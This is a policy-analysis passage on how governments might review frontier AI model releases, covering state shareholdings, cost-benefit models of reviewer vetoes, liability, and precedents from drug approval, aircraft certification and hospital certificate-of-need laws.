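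Governments gave up their golden shares more willingly when they had another way to protect the same interest. ECGI cites research by Benjamin Werner on how countries responded to the rulings. France could abolish its share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because it already screened foreign investment in energy, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany had no substitute for its special rights at Volkswagen and fought for years to keep them. Its revised law still lets the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with 20% of the votes. If this pattern holds, golden shares appeal most to governments that lack a proper regulator. American politicians may be drawn to ownership partly because there is no such regulator for model releases.

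Australia has used a narrower design. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal gave the government information and veto rights over only its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, plus an option to buy that business if control of the company changed. An AI developer could put its most dangerous models in a subsidiary and give a state-linked body the same kinds of rights over that subsidiary alone. These would include information rights, which the US Steel list lacks, but the developer would have to be honest about which models belonged in the subsidiary.

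### State shares and party committees in China

China uses small shareholdings to gain a say in privately run internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. One of the buyer's owners was a fund set up with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates ByteDance and China's public AI services. TikTok has suggested that the arrangement concerns only ByteDance's Chinese business, according to Techdirt. ECGI reports that the government acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, and that these stakes may be only the visible part of a wider network.

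A 1% stake gives the state almost no financial reason to approve a product. Its director can see board papers and object early, which may be more useful to officials than a formal veto. It is unclear whether these rights extend to decisions about AI models. Alibaba and Tencent both became more cautious about releases in autumn 2026, but so did Moonshot, which ECGI does not name among the companies with a state share.

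The Communist Party also influences companies through party committees, which in state-owned firms discuss major business decisions before the board takes them. The committees' role is formally consultative, but their objections can work like a veto because the party has a large say in who runs these firms, and a director who ignored the committee would risk their career. China Telecom, which trains its own large models, is one of these firms.

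Private companies must allow party organisations to operate, but the law does not give those organisations the same role in business decisions. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, so officials who want to influence their releases have to rely mainly on regulation, informal guidance and personal contacts.

The effect of the state shares on investment is hard to isolate. ByteDance and Alibaba gained state shareholders during or soon after a broad crackdown on internet companies, which began in late 2020 when officials stopped Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group from listing on the stock market. If investors then put less money into these companies, they may have been reacting to the crackdown, the new shareholder or both. Comparing them with similar companies that had no state shareholder would help, but officials probably chose the companies with the most influence over public opinion, which would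 have faced heavier regulation anyway. Some investors may even have welcomed a state share as a sign that the company had resolved its conflict with the government.

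## When review improves a decision and when it distorts it

A reviewer can mistakenly let a dangerous decision through, or raise a false alarm by stopping or delaying a safe one. Review is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its false alarms and the time it takes.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose a company is ready to release an AI model that is dangerous with probability p. Release brings society a benefit B if the model is safe and does harm H if it isn't. A reviewer with a veto blocks a share s of dangerous models and a share f of safe ones. The delay from each review also does harm D.

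Compared with letting everything through, review prevents expected harm of p·s·H, because the model has to be dangerous and the reviewer has to notice. It loses expected benefits of (1 − p)·f·B, because the reviewer sometimes stops a safe model. Review therefore pays when

p·s·H > (1 − p)·f·B + D

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often reviewers catch dangerous frontier models (s) or stop safe ones (f). Suppose s is 60% and f is 5%. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model causes $10 billion in harm (H), stopping a safe one forfeits $500 million in benefits (B), and each review causes $20 million in delay costs (D). If 2% of models are dangerous, a review prevents $120 million of expected harm and costs $24.5 million in false alarms and $20 million in delay, so society gains about $75 million. If only 0.5% are dangerous, the review prevents $30 million of expected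 harm and costs about $45 million, so society loses about $15 million. Review breaks even when the share of dangerous models is (f·B + D) ÷ (s·H + f·B), which is 45 ÷ 6,025, or about 0.75%.

Even when review is worthwhile, most vetoes may be mistakes. Out of 1,000 models at the 2% risk, the reviewer would stop 12 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so about four in five vetoes would block a safe model. Review would still be worthwhile because a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The other eight dangerous models would get through, so approval would lower the chance that a model was dangerous only from 2% to about 0.85%.

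| Change to the invented numbers | Gain from review at p = 2% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 0.75% |
| Harm of 100,000 | 1,155.5 | 0.07% |
| Harm of 1,000 | −32.5 | 7.2% |
| Reviewer catches 30% of dangerous models | 15.5 | 1.5% |
| Reviewer stops 10% of safe models | 51 | 1.2% |
| Delay costs 40 | 55.5 | 1.1% |

The probability that a model is dangerous and the size of the harm it could cause matter most to whether review improves a decision, because estimates of them can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. They are also the hardest factors to measure. The reviewer's skill is the next most important. Delay, which companies complain about most, matters less when the probability of danger is 2%, but it can determine whether review helps when dangerous models are rarer than that.

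Forbidding release altogether would be better once p exceeds about 10%, because the dangerous models that pass review would then do more expected harm than all the approved safe ones do good.

The formula assumes that a veto prevents all of the harm H, but an attacker may be able to use a competitor's model instead, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5. If a veto prevents only a tenth of the harm, review loses money at a 2% risk, as the third row of the table shows.

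The formula also assumes that a veto is final, but a developer can often fix a hosted model and release it a few weeks later. If a false alarm reduces B by only a fifth, the break-even risk falls to about 0.4%. H is likely to be larger for downloadable weights, since the developer can't recall them.

Finally, s must be the share of dangers the reviewer catches after the company has finished its own tests. A reviewer that only repeats those tests will find little, even if the tests are good.

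### Advice, vetoes and the company's own effort

So far p has been fixed, but a company can lower it by investigating its own model. The reviewer's powers may affect how hard the company investigates. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In one theory of authority, a boss and a subordinate choose between projects that look alike at first, and each can work to find out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal because choosing blindly might be worse. He then has real authority, although she has formal authority.

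A reviewer with a veto may control very little. If Congress gave CAISI a veto but no more staff, CAISI might approve most of what developers proposed. AISI has no formal authority over OpenAI, but it has had some influence because it found jailbreaks that OpenAI had missed.

The subordinate benefits from investigating only if the boss doesn't overrule him. He investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)·b, where E is the chance that the boss is informed and b is what his favourite project is worth to him. He therefore investigates less when she is more likely to be informed.

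Suppose a developer would have an 80% chance of understanding its release options if nobody could overrule it, and each further increase in that chance takes steadily more effort. If a reviewer with a veto understands the options half the time, the developer's chance falls to 40%. The chance that at least one of them understands the options falls from 80% to 70%, even though two organisations are now looking.

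The developer keeps more of the reward for its work if the reviewer can only advise. If the reviewer's preferred option is worth half as much to the developer as its own favourite, the developer's chance of understanding the options under advisory review is 60%, and the chance that either the developer or the reviewer understands them is back to 80%. This example holds the reviewer's effort constant, but in Aghion and Tirole's full theory, a boss who gives up the right to decide also investigates less.

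The result reverses when both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer monitoring then makes people behave better. A veto tied to a published test, such as whether outsiders can steal the weights, is closer to this case than a veto over anything that worries an official, which fits the original theory better and so is more likely to discourage the company from investigating.

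A frontier reviewer also differs from the boss in the theory because it can refuse a model it doesn't understand. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that if some projects would hurt the boss, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence against the harmful ones. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses a similar point to recommend approval rules for frontier AI, arguing that such rules are designed for industries in which companies know much more than the regulator. A veto may therefore lead developers to produce more evidence for the reviewer but make them less curious about problems the reviewer hasn't asked about.

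Developers may also share less information with reviewers. In the theory, a subordinate whose interests differ greatly from his boss's will hide information that would help her overrule him, but one who keeps the right to decide loses nothing by sharing it. This is a reason to separate jailbreak reporting from the power to punish developers for jailbreaks.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory with people playing for money. The theory's main predictions held, but the effect on effort was larger than expected. Between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort at all, although a little effort cost little and was nearly always worthwhile. Players with authority gave it up in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have earned them more. A large developer has far more at stake than these players, so it is unlikely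 to stop testing entirely. The reluctance to give up control may be more relevant to officials, who could find it hard to give up a temporary veto.

A more recent theoretical paper, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus's *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), considers companies that look specifically for harm. In its model, a company can investigate its product's dangers only by taking resources away from development. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI team working on long-term risks, which was promised 20% of the company's computing resources but never got them.

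Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that make a regulator act efficiently leave the company no reason to investigate its product's dangers. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, so discovering a danger only brings a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose dangers are unknown, but a company that proves how harmful its product is pays a fine that takes all its profit.

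That theory assumes that the regulator acts only after a product goes on sale and that the company can't easily change the product. But pre-release testing happens before the sale, and a developer can patch a hosted model. A developer that finds a jailbreak early can fix it and sell a better product, so it has more incentive to look for problems than the theory implies. The theory's result applies better to dangers that nobody knows how to remove.

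### Which projects get funded

Investors decide whether to pay for a model long before a reviewer sees it. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 12 to the company if released. If the chance of a block is q, the project is worth 12 × (1 − q) on average, so investors will fund it only if q is at most one in six. If delay also reduces the value of a released model from 12 to 11.4, the limit falls to about one in eight.

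The reviewer in the first example blocks 6.1% of all models, so investors would still fund this project. They would drop one worth 10.5, which is worth funding only if the chance of a block is below 4.8%. Review therefore discourages the least profitable projects first, and those aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A company can also spend money on safeguards to reduce the risk of a block. If safeguards costing 0.5 lowered that risk from 15% to 5%, they would add 1.2 to the project's expected value, so even a company that cared only about profit would buy them.

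This example assumes that a blocked project is worth nothing. A frontier developer could still use a blocked model internally, repair it, or apply the lessons to its next model, so it can tolerate a higher risk of being blocked. But the developer would need to know roughly how high that risk is, which is difficult under a secret framework.

*Incentives to innovate and social harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) compares having no rules, fining companies for harmful products, lenient approval and strict approval, taking into account how each affects research. Lenient approval allows a product unless tests show it is harmful, while strict approval requires proof that it is beneficial. If fines can be as large as necessary, approval is never the best choice, because fines can vary with the danger while approval is a yes-or-no decision. If companies can't pay large enough fines, the best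 policy changes as harm becomes more likely, from no rules to fines or lenient approval, and then to strict approval.

This supports strict approval for a frontier model only if serious harm is fairly likely and would cost more than the developer could pay. But Immordino and colleagues assume that a company whose research succeeds also learns whether the result is harmful. Frontier developers often don't know, so even a very large fine may not deter them from the dangerous choice. The paper also assumes that evidence is equally easy to find before and after release. Millions of users will probably discover more about a model than a few testers can, but if its weights have been published, they may discover it too late to prevent harm.

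### Blame and political favour

A reviewer may weigh the two kinds of mistake differently than society would, because the public can see the victims of a miss but few people notice the benefits lost to a false alarm.

Suppose the reviewer in the first example considers a stricter test that catches 70% of dangerous models instead of 60%, but stops 25% of safe ones instead of 5%. At a 2% risk, the stricter test prevents 20 more in expected harm but loses 98 more in benefits. A reviewer who feels only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits would count that loss as 9.8 and adopt the test. Review would then produce a net loss of 2.5 instead of a net gain of 75.5. It would also block about 26% of all models, which exceeds the one-in-six limit for the project costing 10.

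The economist Milton Friedman argued that regulators worry only about mistaken approvals. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, contrasts this with the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's finding that patient groups had made the US drug regulator's wrongful refusals more visible. Frontier developers can also complain loudly, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, but the people who would have benefited most from a delayed model may never know it.

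A regulator that fears both kinds of blame can end up approving a product only partially. In the simplest version of Malladi's theory, the regulator has no idea how likely a product is to be harmful and tries to minimize the worst criticism it could face. It does best by approving the product for part of the market or after a delay, even if it learns nothing by waiting. If critics punished mistakes in proportion to H and B in the first example, such a regulator would let the company serve about 5% of the market (500 ÷ 10,500), whether the chance of danger was 2% or 0.02%.

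GPT-5.6's limited preview looks like a decision of this kind, although officials may have had good reasons to test the model further. Malladi also assumes that everyone eventually learns whether the regulator was right. If a reviewer permanently holds back an AI model, people may never learn that it was safe, so refusal is safer for the reviewer's reputation. Secrecy can protect the reviewer from both kinds of blame, because the public doesn't know what the reviewer decided.

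If officials stop models for political reasons unrelated to safety, they are no more likely to stop a dangerous model than a safe one. At a 2% risk, stopping one model in ten this way would prevent 20 in expected harm but lose 49 in benefits and 20 in delay. Officials might also approve a dangerous model from a company they favoured or one in which the state owned shares.

*Corruption and the regulation of innovation* finds that corruption makes lenient approval worse but can sometimes help under strict approval, by reducing companies' excessive investment. That is a poor reason to tolerate corruption in AI, because a company might bribe officials to approve a catastrophic product.

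### Liability instead of review

The main alternative to review is liability, which David Sacks prefers. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

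Developers know their own risks better than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set the same standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically that low-risk companies then take more care than they should, while high-risk companies take too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk.

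But a company ignores any harm it will never pay for. Suppose the developer in the first example has assets of 2,000 and victims of a disaster have a 50% chance of suing successfully. The developer then expects to pay 1,000 after a disaster that costs society 10,000. A safeguard costing 30 that halves a 2% risk of disaster would prevent 100 of expected harm but save the developer only 10 in expected payments, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

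Using both systems is usually best in this theory. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because liability makes the riskier companies do more than the standard requires. But if companies have too few assets or too little chance of being sued, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation. Ordinary harms from AI, such as a faulty program that costs a customer money, fit the first case, while a catastrophe fits the second, especially if investigators can't trace it to a particular model.

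Liability can also discourage useful products when courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that safety standards set in advance can then encourage innovation, if complying with them reduces or removes a company's liability. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, would shield activities from liability when their benefits to others are large, and keep liability when those benefits are small. A frontier model might bring both large benefits and catastrophic harm, so neither result settles how much protection an approved developer should get. Complete protection would leave the developer little financial reason to look for dangers that the reviewer had missed.

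### Slowing adoption

In the first example, delay only does harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows how waiting can also be valuable. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. Some sectors that switch can't go back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

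Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it comes after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. If the damage exceeds the technology's benefits, a more productive technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage.

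In this theory, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax could slow them down, or the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. This supports controlling how people use AI, for example in power grids, more than withholding a model from everyone.

The timescale fits frontier AI badly because developers replace their models within months. A new model may have a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked, so years of safe experience don't steadily lower the risk. The theory also leaves out foreign competitors that could adopt the technology first. Figueroa and colleagues point out that neither this theory nor a related one by Gans (2024) lets companies or regulators choose how hard to investigate.

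Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology, although they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the opposite extreme, in which new information arrives only after the activity has begun and undoing it is costly. In that case, the reviewer would learn nothing from a long delay before release. A small, closely monitored preview of a hosted model would be more useful, because the developer could learn from real users and still withdraw the model. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the reviewer would want as much evidence as possible from such a preview first.

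## What reviews of drugs, aircraft and hospital building show

Decades of American reviews of new drugs, aircraft and hospital projects provide evidence on how well advance approval works. In each field, the reviewer has a consent right, meaning a company may not sell the drug, put the aircraft into service or build the hospital until an official agrees.

### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, drug makers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, or 180 at most, the drug could go on sale. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked and gave the FDA control over tests on people. It removed the time limit too, so a drug could no longer go on sale until the FDA approved it.

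Congress passed the 1962 rules after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law because its reviewer Frances Kelsey judged the testing inadequate. But the maker had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised experiments. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that ten American women who took the tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. This harm happened before the formal approval decision. The attack on Hugging Face similarly happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations. The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who believe even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

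Far fewer new drugs appeared after the law changed in 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted an average of 41.5 drugs based on a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. This relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 to the law.

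This would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs as they gained experience with them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their markets four years after launch as after one year. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose drugs, were slower to buy them at first, but the drugs' share of hospital sales then rose from 5.6% to 11.8%.

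Peltzman valued the missing drugs at the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what the drugs cost, then subtracted the money the law saved on useless drugs. The net loss was $330 million to $400 million a year, similar to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions. The paper leaves out drug safety. According to Seidman, Peltzman tentatively concluded in a larger study that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary medical advance.

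### How much was the law's fault?

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman countered that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change. The economist Stanley Lebergott objected that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so badly that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety tests were also becoming more elaborate, and companies may already have made the easiest discoveries.

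Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain. Thalidomide had harmed British families directly, and British companies had access to the same science, but Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by about two-thirds in Britain and five-sixths in the United States.

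Grabowski and colleagues assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline. On that assumption, tighter American regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. The true effect may be larger, because Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963 and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law slowed innovation, but wrong to blame it for the entire decline.

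Large companies were best able to bear the new costs. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation made it costlier and riskier. This supports David Sacks's worry about newcomers in AI, although drug trials are a much heavier financial burden than the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

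The cost estimates apply only partly to AI. The main new requirement in 1962 was proof that a drug worked, and none of the American bills would make a developer prove that its model is useful. The 1938 safety review is a closer precedent, but these studies do not measure its cost. The removal of the FDA's deadline is more relevant. Average approval times rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the rough figures that Grabowski and colleagues used.

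Some of the delay came from how the FDA worked. Its staff told Seidman that one official who deeply distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart and circulation drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. In 1973 the FDA assured senators that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. The pharmacologist William Wardell then published evidence that British patients had benefited from drugs unavailable in the United States, and in 1974 an FDA official partly withdrew that assurance.

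Political pressure made it hard for the FDA to correct excessive caution. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, though there had been many into approvals. When the agency reassigned two doctors who had resisted approvals, critics accused it of giving in to industry. A government inquiry later found that officials had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline the doctors, but that the industry did not dominate the agency. Reviewers of AI models could likewise face more pressure over approving a model than over holding one back, particularly after an accident.

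Reviewers can work faster when the need is obvious. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Wardell had suggested saving time another way, by releasing new drugs earlier but only to doctors or hospitals equipped to monitor patients closely. A limited preview of a hosted AI model is a similar approach.

### How strict should approval be?

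A useless drug can pass a trial by luck. The usual American standard allows a 2.5% chance of this. A stricter standard would let fewer useless drugs through, but in a trial of the same size it would also reject more good ones.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%, because dying patients with no good treatment lose far more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. For prostate cancer, which does less harm to the average patient, the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

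Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. Leaving out harm during the trial itself, the expected loss per patient is

½ × (c₁ × α + c₂ × β)

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a good one fails. The harm from a useless drug's side effects is c₁, and the harm from the disease is c₂, both on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death). The half comes from assuming that a drug entering the trial is as likely to work as not.

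The paper sets c₁, the loss from approving a useless drug, at 0.07 for every drug, and c₂, the loss from rejecting a good one, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. In a trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the usual 2.5% threshold would reject about 19% of good drugs, for an expected loss of 0.069. A 27.9% threshold would let more than a quarter of useless drugs pass. But it would reject only about 1.2% of good drugs, and the expected loss would fall to 0.014.

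| Disease | Harm from the disease (c₂) | Best threshold (α) | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version and too lenient for the other five. These results depend on strong assumptions. The threshold would need to be stricter for a drug with unusually dangerous side effects or in a field where most new drugs fail.

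The same reasoning suggests that a single standard for all AI releases would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A hosted model that only a few hospitals and banks can use to repair their own systems could reasonably face an easier test than the same model released with downloadable weights. But Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate harm from national health statistics, while a reviewer of frontier models has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a precise threshold would mostly reflect the reviewer's guesses.

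### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the design far better than most outsiders could, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. False readings from a single sensor set off the program on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

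The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change when they agreed that pilots did not need to learn about MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

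Boeing also had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

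A separate panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on the software, even though it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

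Aircraft can be safe even when certification relies on the manufacturer's staff. From 2010 to 2018, accidents on American passenger airlines killed one passenger, and much of the fleet had been certified this way. The arrangement is weakest when a company changes a design late or has a commercial reason to describe the change as minor. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and a fuller description of MCAS might have made that harder.

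Late changes are routine in AI, and OpenAI disclosed that AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. A law could require developers to report every safety-relevant change made after testing begins and give the reviewer time to repeat the affected tests. Congress made a similar change to aircraft law in December 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and banned interference with employees who act for the FAA. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would face less pressure than Boeing's employees did if the developer could not dismiss them or choose what they saw.

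### Hospitals that must prove a need

Certificate-of-need laws provide the closest evidence on state review of investment. Under these laws, a company that wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy expensive equipment must first convince a state board that the area needs the project. New York passed the first such law in 1964. A 1974 federal law threatened severe financial penalties for states that did not follow. Congress repeatedly postponed the penalties and they never took effect, but nearly every state had complied by the early 1980s.

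Supporters had three main arguments. Insurers often paid hospitals whatever treatment cost, so a hospital could build more beds than patients needed and still recover the money. Concentrating difficult operations in fewer hospitals would give surgeons more practice. Limiting competition would stop new clinics from taking the best-paying patients and leaving public hospitals with those who could not pay.

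In *Certificate of need laws*, Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 articles on whether the laws achieved these aims. The first states to adopt the laws tended to have more hospital beds, and more empty ones, so a simple comparison between states can make a reason for adopting the laws look like an effect of them. Conover and Bailey gave more weight to studies that tried to correct for this, for example by following the same states over time and comparing those that repealed their laws with those that kept them.

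Studies of how certificate of need laws affect costs differ widely in their results. *Certificate of need laws* lists one study in which the laws raised hospital spending by 20.6%, and another in which they lowered it by 1.8% by reducing the number of beds. A study by Conover and Sloan, which used data from 1980 to 1998 and allowed for lasting differences between states, found that repeal had no effect on total health spending. A later study by Bailey, summarised in the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *CON Appendix* (2023), found that hospital charges were 5.5% lower five years after repeal. But charges are list prices, and insurers often pay much less.

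Conover and Bailey found three studies in which the laws reduced deaths, three in which they increased deaths and five that showed no effect. Most of these studies concerned heart surgery, where the results on average favour the laws, which fits the argument that surgeons do better with more practice. But for elderly patients overall, the average result was higher mortality.

Nine studies found that certificate of need laws improved access to care, 16 that they worsened it and two that they made no difference. The studies measured access differently, so the count is only a rough guide. Some looked at charity care, which boards can demand in return for approval, while others looked at travel times or how often patients received a treatment. In one national study listed in *Certificate of need laws*, heart attack patients in states with the laws were 18% less likely to be admitted for a procedure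 to restore blood flow. Other studies looked at how often surgeons performed particular procedures and found that the laws had no effect.

Conover and Bailey estimate that the costs of certificate-of-need laws exceed their benefits by 8%, or about $302 million a year, but they call this figure quite uncertain. They found no national estimate of what applications and delays cost, even though the laws were then more than 50 years old. Their systematic database search stopped at 2010. Mitchell's *Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Limit Spending?*, a review of 20 studies for the free-market Mercatus Center, concludes more firmly that the laws raise costs by restricting competition. A University of Kentucky review, *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?*, reports that most tests in earlier reviews found no evidence that the laws had their intended effects, though parts of the evidence are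 thin.

Existing hospitals can use the process against new competitors. In North Carolina an application typically takes about 90 days and costs $5,000 to $50,000 in direct fees, according to the John Locke Foundation, another free-market group. Competitors may join the case and argue that the board should refuse the application. For example, a town's only hospital, with a fifth of its beds empty, could truthfully tell the board that the town has enough beds, even if a second hospital would be cheaper or better.

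Incumbents may also defend the laws in court. D'Agostino (2023), whose legal group sued for a would-be ambulance operator, told Kentucky legislators that an existing ambulance company had helped the state defend its law. D'Agostino also said state officials had admitted that people were dying because of an ambulance shortage. This is one side's account, but the case shows why an incumbent might spend money to preserve a review.

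These laws were meant mainly to control costs and protect existing services, so their poor record does not show that safety review fails. It is a stronger argument against reviewing whether the market needs another AI model or data centre, because competitors have a reason to say no. They would have less to argue about if the reviewer considered only whether a model is dangerous. Competitors can still supply useful evidence, as Amazon did over Fable 5, but before acting on it, the reviewer should test it independently and let the developer reply.

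Certificate-of-need laws have also outlasted their original justification. Congress repealed the federal law in 1986, but 35 states still had their own when Conover and Bailey published their review. An AI law with an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider whether government review of developers' decisions still worked.

### How frontier models differ

A review delay takes up a larger share of a frontier model's useful life than of a drug's or an airliner's. A drug's chemical formula stays the same during a trial, and an airliner may remain in service for decades, but frontier models change within months. A review as long as the FDA's 27-month average after 1967 would outlast several of them.

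Drug reviewers can compare treated patients with a control group, and aircraft engineers have agreed methods for estimating how often a part will fail. Tests of frontier models have no comparable standards, and the tests soon become too easy for new models. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024. But a program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined use, so a reviewer can count its errors, whereas users may ask a frontier model to do almost anything.

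Disasters also led to improvements in the older reviews. Mark and Scher point out that the government created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. The drug law of 1962 and the aircraft law of 2020 likewise followed deaths that earlier rules had failed to prevent. Mark and Scher warn that waiting for a catastrophe before acting may be too late with AI.

Drug and aircraft regulators can at least limit further harm once they understand a fault. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing repaired it, but no regulator could withdraw an AI model from use once its weights are public.
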